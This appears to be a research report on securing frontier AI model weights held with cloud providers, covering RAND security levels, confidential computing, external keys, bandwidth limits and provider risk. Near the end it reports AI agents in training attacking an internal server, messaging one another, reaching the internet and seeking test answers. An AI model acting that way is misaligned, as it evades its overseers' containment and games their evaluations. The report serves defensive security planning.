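| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and no sharing of machines that hold weights or their keys | 2 |
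| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware, limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except where the model serves users | 8 |

A developer that keeps its weights on shared machines in an ordinary cloud account therefore cannot reach SL3, whatever other protections it adds. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, though a provider might meet it with a special service for one customer.

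RAND lists ChaosDB and Storm-0558 as supply chain attacks, meaning attacks through a supplier. Better passwords at the developer's office would not have helped against either one. RAND warns that strong protection against one type of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another.

The levels are a rough guide. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop a state attacker. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones.

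### Work on the highest level since 2024

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the requirements and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

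The draft's design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. The enclaves run only approved, signed software. If two enclaves need to exchange more data than their limits allow, someone has to carry it between them on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which developers may want to do when no single site has enough power.

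RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task, running a model that has already been trained. It concludes that an SL5 facility for this can be built now with proven technology. The design relies on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facility would also have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services, and proposes detailed design and prototypes as the next step. A company that serves millions of users and updates its models every few weeks would struggle to work within those limits.

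US government standards are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a first draft for NIST, the US standards agency, came out in July. A workshop agenda that NIST (2026) published the same month included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

### What developers say about rented machines

Anthropic described its protections in a February 2026 risk report. Its ASL-3 standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, is meant to protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminals and corporate spies. The company lists a compromise of cloud infrastructure among the threats it plans for, but excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

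The report names ten notable controls. Several would stop someone who had stolen an employee's login: a second employee must approve access to weights, privileged cloud logins expire after an hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks. Another uses the cloud's own policies to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

These controls are less useful if the provider itself fails. If the cloud's identity system enforces a rule, a flaw in that system may let an attacker bypass it. An intruder who reads files through the provider's storage service also doesn't need a second Anthropic employee's approval.

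Confidential computing is not among the ten controls, but Anthropic may still have been using it, since the list covers only notable controls and the company redacted parts of the report. The details may also be out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next edition, says that concern about AI's hacking abilities led to changes in the section on weight security.

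A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. Anthropic's policy at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which the critic took to include teams at the companies that host its weights. Anthropic replied that its protections apply in every cloud where it deploys models, but would not discuss individual partners. The critic's claim is too strong for stored weights, which good encryption can keep secret from the company storing them, but it is close to true for a running model unless confidential computing works.

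Developers that rent from GPU clouds appear to negotiate stricter terms than ordinary customers. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs rent bare-metal servers, insist on "zero-trust policies" and generally give the operator only read-only access to the labs' systems. Zero trust means checking every request, even from inside the network. They don't say which labs do this or what the operator may read. Read-only access is harmless if it covers only temperatures and fault logs, but it is enough to steal the weights if it includes the disk they are stored on.

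### Dedicated hosts and bare metal

Using bare metal or a dedicated host, which runs only one tenant's virtual machines, protects the developer from attacks that need another tenant on the same server, such as a container escape through NVIDIA's toolkit or a processor leak like L1TF Reloaded. The developer's small machines need this isolation too. RAND's SL3 rule against sharing covers servers that hold encryption keys, because a stolen key can be as useful to an attacker as the weights.

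Dedicated machines don't protect against an intruder who has the provider's power to install and wipe servers, or against the weaknesses in shared networks and network cards that the field test found.

A good operator can reduce these risks. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave's customers approve privileged access by its staff, and the system records what the staff type. CoreWeave also checks the servers' firmware before scheduling work on them. But it runs these controls itself, so someone who had taken over its central systems might be able to switch them off.

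The extra cost is modest for a developer that already fills whole servers, as almost all CoreWeave customers do. The main loss is convenience, because virtual machines are quicker to start, copy and back up, and easier to replace when a server breaks. CoreWeave's restrictions also removed some common tools for measuring performance, so users invented awkward workarounds.

### Keys held outside the provider

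A developer can encrypt a checkpoint before uploading it and keep the key on hardware that the provider doesn't run. The provider then can't read the file, and neither can a thief who gets into the bucket through a flaw in the identity system or finds a forgotten backup.

Encryption protects the weights only if the provider can't obtain the key. At SL2, RAND accepts a key management system such as Google's. That keeps keys out of ordinary files, but the provider's identity system still controls who can use them. An attacker posing as an administrator, as the Entra ID flaw allowed, could use the key management system to decrypt the weights.

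Moving the encryption key to an outside service doesn't protect the weights if the provider's storage service can request the key automatically, because a request caused by an intruder would look normal. The weights are better protected if the developer decrypts them itself, on machines that the storage service doesn't control.

Keeping the encryption key elsewhere doesn't protect weights once a server has decrypted them for use. This is also true when another company trains or serves the model for its owner. The Fireworks AI customers whose unfinished weights were exposed could not have withheld the key while Fireworks was training their models.

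The developer also has to keep the key available. If its key server fails, a training run that has crashed can't reload its last checkpoint. If the developer permanently loses the key, it loses every copy of the weights encrypted with that key. RAND's SL5 forbids any way to recover a lost key despite this risk, because an attacker could use it too.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect even a running model from an intruder who controls the provider's hypervisor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next important step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for production on GPUs. Under RAND's conditions, the hardware must resist physical attacks, the key must be created inside the protected chip and never leave it, and the chip must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

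Current chips do not meet the first condition, since researchers have extracted secrets by placing a device inside the server, and sometimes with only control of the host. Thiergart and colleagues point out that part of the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the server's main processor. An attack on an Intel or AMD processor could therefore expose weights on the GPU in the same server.

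The third condition is hard to meet because an attacker may be able to leak data by combining several operations that are each allowed. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products have no defence against this. Restricting the code also hinders researchers. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. Confidential computing therefore suits serving a finished model better than researching a new one.

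### Limits on outgoing traffic

Weights are much larger than most secrets, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 and said it expected eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before anyone noticed.

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying them takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The table gives the times at lower speeds. It includes a 200-gigabyte copy because RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size. A compressed model often works nearly as well as the original, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own.

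| Speed | 2 terabytes | 200 gigabytes | A 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 25 kilobits per second, about RAND's SL4 limit | 20 years | 2 years | A hundredth of a second |
| 32 bytes per second | Nearly 2,000 years | 198 years | 1 second |

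The bottom row uses the speed of the VMScape attack. Even at that slow rate, an attacker can leak the decryption key and then copy the encrypted file from storage at full speed. A limit on outgoing traffic doesn't protect the key, so it has to cover every place where the weights are stored.

A limit of 10 megabits per second leaves time to react only if somebody notices the theft. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, more than twice as long as a thief would need to copy all two terabytes at that speed. RAND's SL4 limit is much stricter, allowing about 5% of the weights' size to leave each year, which for this model is 100 gigabytes.

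That limit is hard to combine with a popular product. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, 25 kilobits per second is about 800 tokens per second, enough to serve perhaps a few dozen users at once from each protected site. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

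If a bandwidth limit is set in the provider's network software, an intruder with the provider's privileges may be able to raise it. RAND's SL4 therefore calls for hardware limits, such as a cable that can't carry more data. But a hardware limit around the training cluster doesn't stop an intruder from reading a checkpoint in a bucket elsewhere. The intruder might not need to take the weights out of the provider's data centre, since they could run the stolen model on machines rented there.

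### Fewer managed services near the weights

Each managed service that can open the weights adds code that may contain a cross-tenant flaw and credentials that an attacker may steal. A developer can reduce this risk by not using the provider's tools for tasks such as converting models or tracking experiments. Amiad recommends turning on only the features that an organisation absolutely needs.

Turning off a service removes all the risk it poses, but only if it is really off. Azure, for example, had turned on the notebook feature behind ChaosDB for customers who never asked for it. The developer still depends on storage, networking and the identity system, which it can't turn off.

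Replacing a managed service takes engineers' time, and their version may have flaws of its own. Replacing one also has a commercial cost, because many companies want to buy AI models from the cloud they already use. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Under RAND's SL3, no third-party service should have access to the weights. That is hard to reconcile with Bedrock, where AWS runs the accounts that hold the models.

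### Fewer providers

Nanos and colleagues write that the largest AI companies are adding suppliers very quickly, each with subcontractors that someone has to check. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so their secrecy may depend on the least secure provider.

Suppose each provider has a 2% chance per year of letting the weights be stolen. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. A developer that stores its weights with five providers keeps them safe for the year only if all five prevent theft. If their failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The chance of theft is therefore 9.6%, almost five times the risk with one provider.

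The failures are actually related, because competing providers use the same Linux kernel, GPU drivers and container software. If half of the 2% comes from shared software that fails everywhere at once, and half from each provider's own mistakes, the total risk with five providers is about 5.9%. Moving to a single provider still lowers it to 2%, but the reduction is smaller than in the first calculation. Shared software also raises the chance that all five providers fail in the same year from about three in a billion to at least 1%, so a second provider may not be a safe place to move to in an emergency.

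Related failures are even worse when an attacker has to get through several barriers in a row. Two barriers that each have a 2% chance of failing will both fail in 0.04% of cases if their failures are unrelated, but in 2% of cases, fifty times as often, if one flaw opens both. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. The federal guidance they build on warns that such variety also complicates systems, which can lead to new mistakes.

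A developer that uses fewer providers has less bargaining power, less choice of scarce accelerators, and, if it has only one provider, no alternative during an outage. It can keep most of the benefit of using fewer providers by storing the weights with only one or two and using several for other work.

### Which measure survives which failure

The table applies these measures to the main kinds of provider-side failure. Using fewer providers has no column because it makes all the failures less likely but stops none of them.

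| Failure | Dedicated machines | Keys outside the provider | Confidential computing | Limits on outgoing traffic | Fewer managed services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant escapes onto a shared server | Stops it | Protects stored copies only | Protects the running model, unless the chip has a flaw | Slows copying if the limit is outside the server | No help |
| A neighbour leaks a key through a shared chip | Stops it | Helps if the key never reaches that server | Not reliable | Can't protect the key | No help |
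| A managed service exposes customers' files | No help | Protects files if the service never gets the key | No help with readable files | No help if the files are outside the limit | Stops it if the service is off |
| The identity system accepts an impostor | No help | Protects stored copies if the impostor can't request the key | Helps if only a verified chip can get the key | Slows copying from the developer's machines | Leaves the impostor fewer ways in |
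| An intruder uses the provider's credentials | Little help | Protects stored copies | Protects the running model, unless the chip has a flaw | Helps if the intruder can't change the limit | Leaves fewer useful credentials |
| Another tenant gets in through the network | No help | Protects stored copies and encrypted transfers | Helps if the links between chips are encrypted | Slows copying if the traffic crosses the limit | No help |
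| Someone opens the server | No help | Protects stored copies only | Current chips can fail | No help if the person carries the data away | No help |

No single measure covers every row of the table. Externally held encryption keys protect stored copies against the widest range of failures. For a running model, dedicated machines keep other customers off the same hardware, while confidential computing is the only measure here designed to keep out the provider's own hypervisor. If the chip's protection fails, a hardware limit on outgoing traffic may still slow the theft enough for the developer to notice. These measures depend on different things, so together they come much closer to RAND's idea of independent layers than several settings in the same cloud account would.

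### The case for relying on a large provider

A developer could avoid other tenants by building its own data centre. It would then have to do all the provider's work itself, including guarding the building, updating the drivers and configuring the network. The GPU clouds in the 2026 field test show how easily a specialised company can get this wrong. The developer would also probably still use the same NVIDIA drivers as everyone else.

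Large providers have advantages that few developers can match. AWS has mathematical proofs for part of the software that separates its virtual machines, and Microsoft blocked the route used in CosmosEscape within two days of the report. Outside researchers constantly test these providers' services, but almost no outsiders can test a developer's private systems. RAND estimates that a security team needs at least two dozen people for SL3 and about 100 for SL4. It advises small and medium-sized organisations to rely on large, trusted platforms because security they build themselves is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

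Frontier developers have more money, but their systems have failed too. Nanos and colleagues reconstruct how AI agents that OpenAI was training attacked an internal server for software packages on 8 May 2026. Other agents began leaving messages for one another there, and on 26 May they used the server to get access to the internet. OpenAI discovered this only on 4 July, when the agents had overloaded the server. Four days after the repair, the agents were using it again. They wanted the answers to a test, but an intruder looking for weights could also have used those two months.

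Developers have also been careless with weights. In the 2025 talk *Security*, the speaker said that some were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which are much less safe than a well-run cloud account. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report which concluded that neither existing data centres nor the AI labs could stop a state from stealing weights. If that is still true, moving weights between them doesn't protect them from a state.

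Account boundaries also stop many ordinary mistakes and thefts. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in a separate account that only 20 people can open. An engineer on the website team accidentally publishes a password, and a criminal uses it to copy everything in the website's account. The weights are safe because the password doesn't open their account. Stolen logins and similar identity problems are far more common in investigated cloud incidents than cross-tenant flaws, so this protection is valuable even though it depends on the provider.

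The argument for using a large provider is strongest for a developer that mainly fears criminals and its own mistakes. It is weaker for a developer whose model a state would spend years trying to steal, because states also target large providers, and one stolen key can give access to many customers' data. Even in that case, RAND advises the best-funded organisations to add their own protections to established infrastructure. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo doubts that market forces alone will lead companies to pay for enough of these protections.
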